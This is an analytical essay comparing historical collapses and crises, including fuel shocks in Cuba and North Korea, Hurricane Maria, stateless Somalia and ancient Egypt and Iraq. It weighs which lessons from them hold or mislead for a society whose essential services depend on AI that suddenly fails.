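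North Korea had used about twice as much energy per person as China in 1990, and its farms ran on tractors, electric irrigation and chemical fertiliser. By 1993 Russian exports to the country had fallen by 90 percent. Energy Skeptic's *What happens to a country when the oil is cut off*, a blog post, puts oil imports from all countries in 1996 at 40 percent of their 1990 level. Hayes, Von Hippel and Williams, in *Fuel and Famine*, call the energy shortage an immediate cause of the collapse in farming. As Friedrichs describes it, the failure went round in a loop:

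1. Tractors and lorries ran short of fuel.
2. Less coal reached the fertiliser plants and power stations.
3. Electricity became unreliable, which interrupted irrigation pumps and electric trains.
4. With fewer trains, even less coal reached the plants, and less food reached the cities.

North Korea's breakdown was a real cascade, although it took years, while a power grid can fail in seconds. Fertiliser use fell by more than 80 percent between 1989 and 1998. Farmers turned to oxen, which eat food that people could have eaten, and families burned plant matter for heat, which left the soil poorer. Rice and maize production fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998. That is close to the long-run maize loss in Moersdorf and colleagues' model, but floods and drought caused part of North Korea's loss.

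Friedrichs uses an estimate that the famine of 1995 to 1998 killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. *Occurrence and overlap of natural disasters, complex emergencies and epidemics* gives a much wider range, from 220,000 to 2.5 million.

### Why only one of them had a famine

Both countries were one-party dictatorships, so authoritarian rule alone can't explain the difference. North Korea saved most of its remaining fuel for the army and kept its economy closed, which protected the privileges of its elite. Cuba instead let in tourists, legalised some private trade and encouraged people to grow their own food. *Cuba's cardiovascular risk factors* notes that income inequality rose as the country changed its policies.

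Cuba also had farms that relied less on the supplies it had lost. About 4 percent of farmers had kept their own plots after the revolution, and another 11 percent belonged to private cooperatives. They used less fuel and fewer chemicals than the state farms, and they still knew older methods. Former farmers who had moved to the cities taught their neighbours to grow food, and by the mid-1990s Havana had hundreds of gardening clubs. The small farms gave Cuba a fallback for producing food, much as old manual controls would give a fallback to a utility that lost its AI.

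Friedrichs gives most of the credit to close families and neighbourhoods. In a survey of vulnerable parts of Havana, 86 percent of people said they could count on relatives, 89 percent on neighbours and 97 percent on friends. He has no such survey for North Korea, so it is hard to know whether its people had less support or their neighbours had nothing to share.

Luck and outside help mattered too. Cuba had a mild climate, foreign investment, aid, and money from relatives abroad. North Korea lost its second patron, China, soon after its first. China began demanding hard currency for its exports in 1993, and according to Energy Skeptic it cut its shipments of "friendship grain" from 800,000 tons that year to 300,000 the next. The missing 500,000 tons could have fed more than two million people, about a tenth of the population, for a year.

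The two shocks may not have been the same size, either. A more conservative US government estimate puts the fall in Cuba's oil consumption at only 20 percent between 1989 and 1992. If that estimate is closer to the truth, Cuba did better partly because it lost less oil. With only two countries and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The comparison does show that an industrial country can lose much of its fuel without a famine, and that simple farms and food from abroad both improve its chances of avoiding one.

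Cuba is in its second fuel crisis. The United States cut off Cuba's oil supplies in January 2026, when the grid was already struggling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026). CBS News reported in *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) that the grid had collapsed at least six times that year by September. The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) puts the count at eight by mid-October and blames ageing power stations as well as scarce fuel. YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people are waiting for surgery and 3.5 million are short of water. Cuba coped with its first fuel crisis, but that evidently does not guarantee it will cope with this one, particularly with equipment that is thirty years older.

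### The Soviet Union itself

Soviet citizens lost their state, currency and planned economy within a few years. Oil production fell from 12 million barrels a day in 1988 to 7 million in 1995, according to The Tyee (2013). Much of the fall came after the country broke up in 1991, so it was partly a result of the collapse, although The Tyee presents it as a cause. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many workers went months without pay.

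Russia had no famine after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many city families had garden plots, and by the mid-1990s household plots produced about nine-tenths of the country's potatoes. Russia also imported food and borrowed from abroad. Most homes kept their heat and electricity.

Even so, many people died early. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that 2.5 to 3 million more middle-aged Russians died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 rates. Heart disease, alcohol and violence accounted for much of the increase. The total is higher than most estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine, although Russia had about seven times as many people. Judging a breakdown only by whether people have food and power would miss these deaths.

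### Counting the dead in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its power grid. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about the remaining 102 days of the year. The average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households had no electricity for the whole period. The following May, 13,000 customers still had no power, according to Greentech Media's *Hurricane-Linked Deaths Top 4,600 in Puerto Rico*.

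Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care and nearly a tenth directly on the hurricane. About 14 percent of households had trouble getting medicines, and almost 10 percent reported problems with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

Estimates of the death toll differ enormously because researchers counted different things:

- **64.** The government counted only deaths whose paperwork named the hurricane as a cause, as *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains.
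- **1,139.** Researchers compared death certificates for September to November with the usual number for each month, KFF Health News reported.
- **1,650.** Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared about six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier.
- **2,975.** Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, modelled how many deaths to expect over six months and allowed for people leaving the island.
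- **4,645.** Kishore and colleagues compared the death rate in their household survey with the official rate for the same period in 2016.

The last figure became famous, but it has a very wide margin of error. The surveyed households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, and a similar survey could easily have found 26 or 50 by chance. The resulting death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people a year was therefore uncertain by about 32 percent. To find the excess, the researchers subtracted the normal rate of about 8.8, leaving 5.5. Subtracting did not reduce the uncertainty, which now equaled 83 percent of the smaller number, so the estimate runs from 793 to 8,498 excess deaths. Asked how many people had died, the team wrote "we do not know exactly" in a guide published by the Harvard FXB Center (2018).

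The survey also missed the deaths of people who had lived alone, because nobody was left in the household to respond. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with a slightly wider range of 1,506 to 9,889.

Migration explains much of the gap between 1,650 and 2,975. In the year before the storm, about 500 of every 100,000 residents died in the months that Cowan and colleagues studied. If 200,000 people then left the island, about 1,000 deaths that would normally have occurred there would occur elsewhere or not at all. A simple comparison with the previous year would therefore miss about 1,000 deaths caused by the storm. When Santos-Burgoa and colleagues did not account for this migration, their estimate was only about 1,200. The right correction also depends on who left. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, people who had left and not returned had a median age of 25, and young people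 rarely die in any six-month period.

Any estimate based on excess deaths attributes every unexpected death to the storm. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (2020) uses records from 2010 to 2016 to predict deaths for each month of 2017, then counts the difference between actual and predicted deaths after the storm as excess deaths. A bad flu season in those months would therefore raise the estimate too. A review cited by Cowan and colleagues puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths, which is consistent with the official records and well inside the survey's range.

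That is about one death for every thousand residents, compared with 30 to 50 per thousand in North Korea's famine. Puerto Rico imports most of its food and could not have fed itself for three months, but ships and aircraft kept coming from the mainland United States, and people could also leave. Of those who moved out of their homes because of the hurricane, 41 percent went to the mainland. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* reports that even with that help, the danger lasted longest in the poorest places.

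### Somalia without a state

Kemp offers Somalia as modern evidence for his claim that collapse can benefit ordinary people. The dictator Siad Barre fell in January 1991, and no national government replaced him for years. In Wismayer's interview, Kemp said from memory that over the next decade maternal mortality fell by 30 percent, mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent.

Those numbers closely match Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, who compared 18 measures of welfare in 1985–1990 with the same measures in 2000–2005. Fourteen improved, including these:

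| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |

The 24 percent fall is therefore in infant mortality, not in deaths generally. Adult literacy fell from 24 to 19 percent, and school enrolment fell from 13 to 7.5 percent.

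Leeson's choice of dates is a bigger problem than these slips. He compares the late 1980s with the early 2000s, which leaves out 1991 and 1992, when war and drought killed about 300,000 people. That was around 4 percent of the population, a share similar to North Korea's losses. He acknowledges this gap, but his result describes only people who survived the collapse or were born after it.

The data are also poor. *Somalia after state collapse*, another study of the same question, advises treating them with "extreme caution". One improvement Leeson reports is a fall in the share of babies with low birth weight from 16 percent to 0.3 percent. The second figure can hardly be right, since it is far below the rate in any rich country.

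Leeson checked whether Somalia's gains were part of a regional improvement, and found that it did better than its neighbours on most of the measures he could compare. But Ethiopia, which had a government throughout, made larger gains in life expectancy, infant survival and sanitation. In Kenya, AIDS was a major cause of a fall in life expectancy. The comparison with neighbours therefore gives only weak support to the idea that losing the state helped Somalia.

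Somalia's economy made it easier to do without a state. Livestock accounted for about 40 percent of national income and 65 percent of exports. A herder can walk cattle to market without a power grid or a ministry. The recorded cattle trade into Kenya grew even during the worst of the civil war, and by 2000 it had more than doubled.

Foreign aid is a less likely explanation, because it shrank from 58 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 9 percent. Money sent home by Somalis abroad became very important instead. Leeson argues that the collapse allowed this, since Barre's government had outlawed an earlier system for sending money. He may be right, but the relatives who sent the money needed jobs in functioning countries.

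Barre's state had also provided very few services for people to lose. By the end of the 1980s, it spent less than 1 percent of national income on economic and social services, while the army and administration accounted for 90 percent of its running costs. Somalia therefore meets the conditions behind Kemp's lesson from Rome, because it had an exploitative state and many people who could live off the land. Although its collapse was recent, it is a poor guide to a city that would lose its water supply if its computers failed.

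### The world between 1914 and 1945

Only one modern breakdown covered the whole world. Davies argues that by 1914 railways, steamships and the telegraph had created a global system of trade and finance, which then broke down over three decades. World trade volume fell by roughly a quarter to a third between 1929 and 1932. In his account, China, India and much of Africa suffered more in the Depression than the United States did. Germany, the United States and the British Empire each tried to protect themselves by partly withdrawing from the system, which Davies thinks made the crisis worse for everyone.

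Japan shows how a country can react when it depends on a supplier it doesn't trust. It imported about 90 percent of its oil, most of it from California. Friedrichs describes how fear of being cut off drove Japan to seize territory, and how the American embargo of July 1941 pushed it into a wider war for oil from the East Indies. By 1945 people were digging up pine roots to make fuel. An outside society that can rescue a country can also cut off its supplies, as has happened to Cuba in 2026.

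The two world wars killed between 75 and 100 million people. An older estimate cited by MSF-CRASH, a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières, puts deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 at about 7 million. War and government policy caused most of these deaths. In the United States, where a quarter of workers had no job in 1933, life expectancy rose during the worst years of the Depression. Americans had lost income, but their farms, waterworks and power stations still ran.

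Besieged cities within this period are a closer match for losing essential services. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* includes two such cases among its five well-known famines. In the winter of 1944–45, German restrictions, a rail strike and frozen canals cut off the cities of the western Netherlands. Rations fell below 1,000 kilocalories a day, and about 20,000 people died before the Allies brought food and liberated the cities in the spring. In Leningrad, probably 800,000 or more civilians died during a siege of almost 900 days. Neither population could have fed itself, but the Dutch were hungry for a much shorter time.

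### How close the cases come

The table compares each case with a severe AI breakdown, meaning one that reaches several continents, leaves few outsiders able to help, hits people who can't grow their own food, and stops services within days. "Yes" means the case matches on that point.

| Case | Several continents? | Little outside help? | Unable to feed themselves? | Loss within days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
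| Cuba, 1990s | No | No: tourism, aid, money from relatives | Partly: half the food came from abroad | No: about four years |
| North Korea, 1990s | No | Partly: food aid came late | Partly: highly urban, but with many farmers | No: several years |
| Soviet Union | Partly: its allies abroad suffered too | No: loans and imported food | Partly: many families had plots | No: several years |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | No | No: mainland United States | Yes | Yes |
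| Somalia after 1991 | No | No: aid and money from relatives | No: many herders and farmers | Partly: the state fell after a long civil war |
| World, 1914–1945 | Yes | Partly: some large economies still worked | Partly: most people farmed, but besieged cities could not | Partly: sudden shocks within a long crisis |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a single missing condition can make a lesson inapplicable. Puerto Rico best shows what happens when city people suddenly lose power and water, but it offers almost no guidance on a failure that also reaches the mainland. The crisis of 1914 to 1945 is the best guide to how governments behave when the whole system is in trouble, but most people who lived through it depended much less on machines.

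In every local case, the rest of the world was still working. Puerto Ricans could fly to Florida, Somalis received money from abroad, and even North Korea eventually got food aid. The death rates in these cases are therefore probably lower than they would be in a worldwide failure that cut services just as deeply. No one can work out how much lower, because there is no comparable case in which outside help never came.

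None of them involved the loss of AI, either. Recent digital outages are more like an AI failure, but most ended within about a day, whereas the long breakdowns began with a loss of fuel, equipment or government. North Korea's railway workers still knew how to run trains but lacked the electricity to do it. After an AI failure, a railway might have track, trains and power but no staff who could plan a timetable. The staff might relearn how to do it in weeks, far sooner than North Korea could replace its oil, but the people who could have taught them might have retired.

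## Which lessons hold and which mislead

Eight lessons recur in writing about ancient collapse, and people could act on any of them in deciding how far to rely on AI. A lesson holds if the conditions behind it would still be present when an AI-dependent world lost its AI. It holds with changes if the same mechanism would operate but people would have to prepare for it differently. It misleads if a condition is missing and anyone who trusted it would prepare badly.

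The judgments below apply to a severe failure, one that reaches several continents and stops services within days. In a local outage, with the rest of the world working normally, relying on some of the reassuring lessons would do little harm.

### Links that bring wealth also carry failure

As Kemp summarises him, Cline thinks trade made the Late Bronze Age states rich but also reliant on one another. *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) gives food and tin as examples of what they needed. Smiths made bronze from roughly one part tin to nine parts copper, and few regions have any tin. A palace whose supplier failed could melt down old bronze for a while but could not make much more.

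Trade also protects people. The geographer Karl Butzer writes in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012) that large Mediterranean cities depended on Polish wheat shipped by sea from the fifteenth century. Imported grain could feed a city when its own harvest failed. Butzer calls such networks a stabilising force, but adds that their breakdown can hurt people far away.

Whether links do more good than harm depends largely on how likely the partners are to fail together. A drought in Sicily did not usually ruin the harvest in Poland. But if a hundred cities run their waterworks on the same AI, one faulty update could disable it in all of them.

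Cline's lesson holds with changes. Failure now spreads faster, partly because companies keep little stock. Jehn notes that factories often have less than a month's supply of critical parts, and that floods in Thailand in 2011 closed factories on several continents as hard drives and other parts ran out. AI also adds common-mode failure, in which systems that depend on the same software or cloud supplier fail together. A Bronze Age kingdom that imported nothing had little to fear from its neighbours' troubles except invasion and refugees, but a country today could stop all its imports and still lose its AI if a shared supplier failed. Its software and cloud suppliers therefore matter as much as its trading partners.

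### Stocks are no use if nobody can reach them

In 1156 BC, the craftsmen who worked for Ramesses III of Egypt went on strike because they had not received their food and wages. Butzer writes that the vizier, the king's chief minister, could find only half the wheat they needed because the temple stores were empty. Grain prices had been rising since about 1170 and eventually reached eight times the standard price, and occasionally 24 times. They did not fall quickly until about 1100.

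Poor Nile floods probably triggered the famines, but Butzer also blames a lack of support from the priests who controlled the temple granaries. When the next king came to the throne, the High Priest's representatives, rather than the king's treasury, paid the royal workmen in food and silver. So Egypt still had at least some of its wealth, but the king's rivals controlled it.

The usual lesson is that stocks and spare capacity decide who survives. This still holds, but with changes, because people may now need the failed service to reach the stocks. Suppose a warehouse holds 30 days of food for a city, but without its AI the staff can send out only a tenth of the usual amount each day. The food would last 300 days, but people would starve long before then.

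People would also need to keep different things in reserve. Grain was the most important stock in the ancient world, and it keeps for years in a dry store. After an AI failure, a city might be shorter of people who can run a control room by hand than of grain, and their skill fades if they don't use it. Utilities therefore need to give spare operators regular practice as well as store spare pumps.

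### Slow collapses and fast failures

Butzer's conclusion that collapse is rarely abrupt is probably the best support for the belief that people will have time to adapt. Egypt's Old Kingdom broke down over a few decades, and the consequences unfolded over more than a century. In medieval Iraq, a breakdown that began in the tenth century took up to 300 years. Life & Letters (2012), a University of Texas magazine, says his cases lasted a century or two and were therefore neither abrupt nor inevitable. Tainter says much the same in his interview with Gilbert, who reports that tipping points in recorded history often took centuries.

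A slow decline gives farmers time to change crops, families time to move and rivals for power time to settle on a new ruler. Lesser crises were often long too. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) reviews Hoyer and colleagues' dataset of 168 crises from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century. The median crisis lasted 22 years, although some ended within a year and others lasted more than 200.

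This lesson is misleading for an AI failure. Butzer suggests that past events took longer partly because people could not communicate quickly. More importantly, most people had food and water that did not depend on the government, so they could still eat and drink while a king lost his provinces one at a time. A city that lost its AI-run pumps would have a day or two before it ran out of water. Fast communication also speeds up repairs, but only if someone still knows how the system works.

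Even in the past, a state could end with little outward warning. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) tracked the size of 168 empires by counting how many modern countries each one covered. On average, those that lasted less than three centuries grew to their full size and stayed there until the end. Longer-lived empires did shrink over the last fifth of their lives, but most were still large when they fell. This measure is crude, since it counts Luxembourg the same as Russia, but Ciliberti found that it roughly matched earlier maps for several large empires.

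Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, offer a possible reason. In their mathematical model, factions choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little discontent is usually harmless, but it can bring the state down suddenly once political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test the model against, so it shows only that such a sudden fall is possible.

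The slow part of an AI breakdown would come before the failure, during the years when firms dismiss the staff and scrap the older software that could have taken over. Butzer's cases have a similar phase. In the Old Kingdom, pharaohs exempted more and more temple land from tax over about 160 years, until the state had little left for a crisis. People would have to adapt to an AI breakdown during its slow phase, when nothing seems to be wrong.

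### Whether ordinary people would do no worse

Kemp claims that collapse often spared or even helped ordinary people, mainly because they escaped taxes, war and slavery. Jehn adds that collapse usually wiped out debts. A farmer who owed grain to a landlord gained if the landlord fled and the records burned.

Most people today would not gain in this way. A household with a mortgage usually also has wages and savings, and banks and employers keep the records of all three on computers. A failure that stopped the bank from collecting the mortgage would probably also stop the household from getting paid. If the bank restored its records a month later, the household would still owe the debt.

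There is little disagreement about this verdict, because even Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse. Jehn largely accepts Kemp's account of the past but describes an important exception. Some Roman regions had specialised in one crop and traded it for everything else they needed, so they suffered badly when long-distance trade ended. For this reason, he thinks the fall of Rome was bad for a large part of its population. The lesson misleads today because almost everyone in a modern city is specialised to that degree.

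### Returning to the land

Butzer describes how peasants in the ancient Near East who faced impossible rents, taxes or demands for labour left their villages and lived partly by herding, out of the tax collector's reach. He calls the result "a fiscal wasteland, but not a deserted landscape". Tainter similarly describes collapse as rapid simplification, which in his theory can make economic sense when complexity takes more resources than it is worth.

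But even in the ancient world, some people could simplify much more easily than others. In Egypt, the Nile flooded natural basins every year, and farmers only improved on what the river already did. If the government fell and nobody managed the irrigation, the land could still feed a smaller population. The plains of southern Iraq needed long artificial canals, which took a lot of labour and money to maintain and far more to rebuild.

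The Sasanian Empire, which ruled the region until the seventh century, built an unusually elaborate network of crossing canals there. Catastrophic floods began to damage the network after 628, and the Arab conquest followed within a few years. The new rulers kept local tax clerks but abandoned the canal system and dug simpler canals that watered less than half the area. Butzer thinks the new elite probably did not know the Sasanian methods.

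Irrigation recovered somewhat after 750 but broke down again before the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, and nobody restored it until the twentieth century. Over the whole period, the population may have fallen by as much as 95 percent, although Butzer warns that archaeologists inferred this from pottery, an imperfect guide.

This may be the closest ancient parallel to a world that depends on AI. The land could support its population only with a complicated canal system, and the people who took charge probably did not understand it. The parallel is inexact because canals silt up over years, while software can fail in seconds. The case still shows that a government can keep its administrators and lose its technical knowledge.

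Modern city dwellers are in a weaker position than the farmers of Iraq, because most lack land, seed and farming skills. Jehn argues more generally that a complex economy has no easy way back to a simpler one. Going back to the land is therefore a misleading model for feeding people after an AI failure. Simplifying a particular service can still work. For example, dispatchers can go back to planning lorry routes by phone while the lorries still deliver food from modern farms.

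### Why past lifespans don't show that collapse is due

The most alarming lesson, that our civilisation must be due to fall because every past one did, assumes that societies have a normal lifespan and that ours has used up most of it. That every past civilisation fell is nearly true by definition, because we call a civilisation "past" only after it has fallen.

Ciliberti found that his 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, and that half of them lasted more than 210. The 298-year average does not imply that the United States, which turned 250 in 2026, has 48 years left. The United States may not even count as one of his empires, because he excludes federations of equal members.

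The lifespans Ciliberti found closely fit the curve for states that do not age, meaning that their risk of ending stays constant, at about 0.34 percent a year. On that curve, an empire has about a 29 percent chance of ending within the next century whether it is 10 or 1,000 years old, and its average time remaining is always 298 years. A statistical test found no significant departure from the curve, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the curve is right. He also took the average lifespan from the same data he tested, which makes a good fit easier to get.

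Researchers disagree about whether age matters:

- **Risk rises, then levels off.** Scheffer and colleagues found that states grew more fragile over their first two centuries or so.
- **Risk stays the same.** *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* agrees with Ciliberti, and reports that Anders Sandberg also concluded in 2023 that civilisations do not age.
- **Risk falls.** *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* found that older states are generally less likely to be destabilised. It measured unrest, though, and a state can have a great deal of unrest without ending.

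Researchers disagree partly because they define a single state differently. Ciliberti counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. If he had split Rome in two or joined the dynasties together, some of the lifespans in his data would have been very different. Running every test on one list of states, with the same rules for when a state begins and ends, would settle the dispute. But none of the three answers implies that a particular society is due to fall.

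Most states did not end in collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World history in which states break down once there are too many elites for the positions available. About 30 percent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If the same share applied to Ciliberti's empires, their chance of breaking down internally within a century would be about 9 percent instead of 29. This is only an illustration, since it combines a simulation with real cases. In the data Jehn reviews, only about 5 percent of crises led to any kind of collapse.

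The risks have also changed. In *State Death*, Fazal examines two centuries of invasion and occupation and finds that far fewer states have died since the Second World War. She credits this partly to a norm against conquest, which the United States has promoted. If conquest ended most states in the past and is now rare, old death rates will overstate today's risk. They could become relevant again if the norm broke down.

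People have also tried to predict a society's future from its age alone. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, describes an idea from Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb that things which don't wear out, possibly including civilisations, are likely to last longer the longer they have already lasted. The physicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 percent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Industrial society is about 250 years old, so by this rule it should last between 6 and 9,750 more years. That range is too wide to help anyone decide whether to keep manual controls at a power station. Roman says such reasoning cannot predict when a given society will collapse.

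Tainter's argument is more careful than the popular version. He told Gilbert that collapse becomes a "mathematical likelihood" once a society gets less and less in return for added complexity, because it will eventually face a disaster it lacks the resources to handle. His argument describes a condition that people can investigate and perhaps change, and does not predict when collapse will happen. Tim Lenton, who worked with Scheffer, told the University of Exeter that some past societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves.

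In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says it is unclear whether the pattern in these figures applies to existing states, which modern technology and economic cooperation may make more stable. A highly AI-dependent world would lose much of that added stability if the technology failed. But its risk would come from how its services were built, so a new country could have the same weakness as one a thousand years old.

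### The eight verdicts

| Lesson | Whose work people base it on | What has changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that bring wealth also carry failure | Cline | Places that never trade can depend on the same AI | Holds with changes |
| Stocks and spare capacity decide who survives | Butzer, Jehn | People may need the failed service to reach the stocks | Holds with changes |
| Institutions and inequality matter more than the shock | Butzer, Kemp, Jehn | People help to set the size of the shock by choosing how much to rely on AI | Holds with changes (close) |
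| Collapse is slow enough to adapt to | Butzer, Tainter | Services can stop in minutes, and city supplies last days | Misleads |
| Ordinary people do no worse | Kemp, who limits it to the past | Most people live on the services they would lose | Misleads |
| Another society will carry on | Davies, Tainter | Distance no longer keeps a society out of the failure | Holds with changes (close) |
| People can simplify and return to the land | Butzer, Tainter | City dwellers lack land, seed and farming skills | Misleads |
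| Every past civilisation fell, so ours is due | Popular readings of Scheffer and colleagues | States now die less often, and age gives no date in any case | Misleads |

The table simplifies some of these scholars' views. Butzer warns against applying his model unchanged to the present, and he considers much of the alarmist writing that cites ancient collapse simplistic and unhelpful.

### A close call: institutions or the size of the shock

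Much evidence shows that similar shocks can have very different results. In Butzer's cases, the most common early sign of breakdown was institutional failure, such as incompetence, corruption, disputed succession or the loss of trade networks. It appeared in every case except possibly Axum, a kingdom in what is now Ethiopia and Eritrea. *Critical perspectives on historical collapse* (Butzer and Endfield, 2012) introduces studies of 12 societies under stress, of which seven suffered severe transformation and five avoided breakdown. According to Resilience, the Maya had survived five earlier droughts and kept growing before the one that coincided with their collapse.

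Kemp explains this in four steps, which Jehn sets out. Institutions that take too much from people create inequality. Inequality leads to corruption and fighting among elites, which weaken the society until almost any drought, war or epidemic can bring it down. *Democracy and resilience* (Jehn, 2023) reviews research by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine on how societies coped with the cold that followed the sixth-century eruptions. In Peregrine's studies, societies that gave more people a say in politics tended to adapt better.

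The opposing argument is that some shocks are too large for any government to withstand. Jehn's review of survival factors begins with the size of the shock, and gives the example of a drought severe enough to break a well-prepared society. Butzer's category of institutional failure is also very broad. He includes the loss of trade networks, but Old Kingdom Egypt lost an important trading partner because the Akkadians destroyed the port of Byblos, not because the pharaoh was incompetent. Hindsight may also lead historians to look harder for corruption in states that fell.

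The Black Death shows how hard it is to separate the effects of institutions from those of farming systems. Hoyer and colleagues contrast England, where workers gained rights and wealth became more evenly spread, with Egypt, where the elite responded mostly with repression. The difference may reflect institutions, but it may also reflect how each country farmed. Egyptian farming relied on irrigation works that needed a lot of labor, so losing the same share of workers may have done more damage there than in England, where farmers mostly relied on rain.

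With AI, institutions matter even more before the failure than after it. A pharaoh could not choose how far the Nile would fall, but a government can decide whether its waterworks must keep controls that run without AI. That decision can determine whether the same software fault is a nuisance or a disaster. Waiting for a bad outage to prompt such rules would be unwise, because Hoyer and colleagues found no link between how severe a crisis was and how much reform followed. Most crises led to no reform, and complicated bureaucracies seemed to make reform harder.

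After the failure, good institutions can help only within limits. If a city still receives 1,600 kilocalories of food per person a day, fair rationing could keep most people alive for months, while hoarding by a few would starve others. If it receives 600, many people will die however fairly the government shares the food.

The lesson about institutions is stronger than the one about inequality, because high inequality was too common among past societies to predict collapse by itself. Inequality could still matter in an AI failure if wealthy districts had generators and private wells and so put little pressure on the government to protect everyone else's power and water.

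The best way to learn whether the size of the shock or the kind of government matters more would be to compare cities that depended equally on AI and lost it for the same length of time but were governed differently. If deaths varied little among them, the size of the shock would matter more. No such comparison exists. Butzer was fairly optimistic in 2012 because modern states have more administrative experience, better information and more educated citizens than ancient ones. But a government that depended on AI might lose much of that experience and information when the AI failed.

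### The other close call: whether another society will carry on

Davies and Tainter both warn that a worldwide system could fail as a whole. Jehn is more reassuring about ordinary crises, arguing that no state has collapsed in a lasting way since decolonisation because other countries step in when a state struggles, often for profit. He makes an exception for a shock that hits the whole global system at once.

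An AI failure could in principle be total, but the available evidence points to a patchy one, which would most likely leave somebody with power, factories and food to spare. The verdict is therefore "holds with changes".

The surviving societies that could help might be on another continent if neighbouring countries had all bought from the same AI supplier. Help would also have to arrive much sooner than it did in the ancient world. The Eastern Roman Empire could take sixty years to send an army to Italy because Italians still had food in the meantime.

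Because of the decline in conquest that Fazal describes, a country that lost its essential services today might be less likely to lose its independence as well. But an ancient conqueror who wanted tax revenue had a reason to get the farms and canals working again, while a foreign government that can't keep the territory has less to gain from repairing it. Aid, trade and fear of refugees might be reason enough to repair a small country, but it is much less clear that they would be enough for a country the size of India.

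Whether this lesson holds depends on how many essential services in the largest industrial economies would survive the failure of each major group of AI systems. If China could keep its ports, grid and transformer factories running when American AI systems failed, and the United States could do the same when Chinese systems failed, the lesson would be fairly safe. If both countries relied on the same piece of software for those services, the lesson would mislead, and the world would have no outsider large enough to count on.
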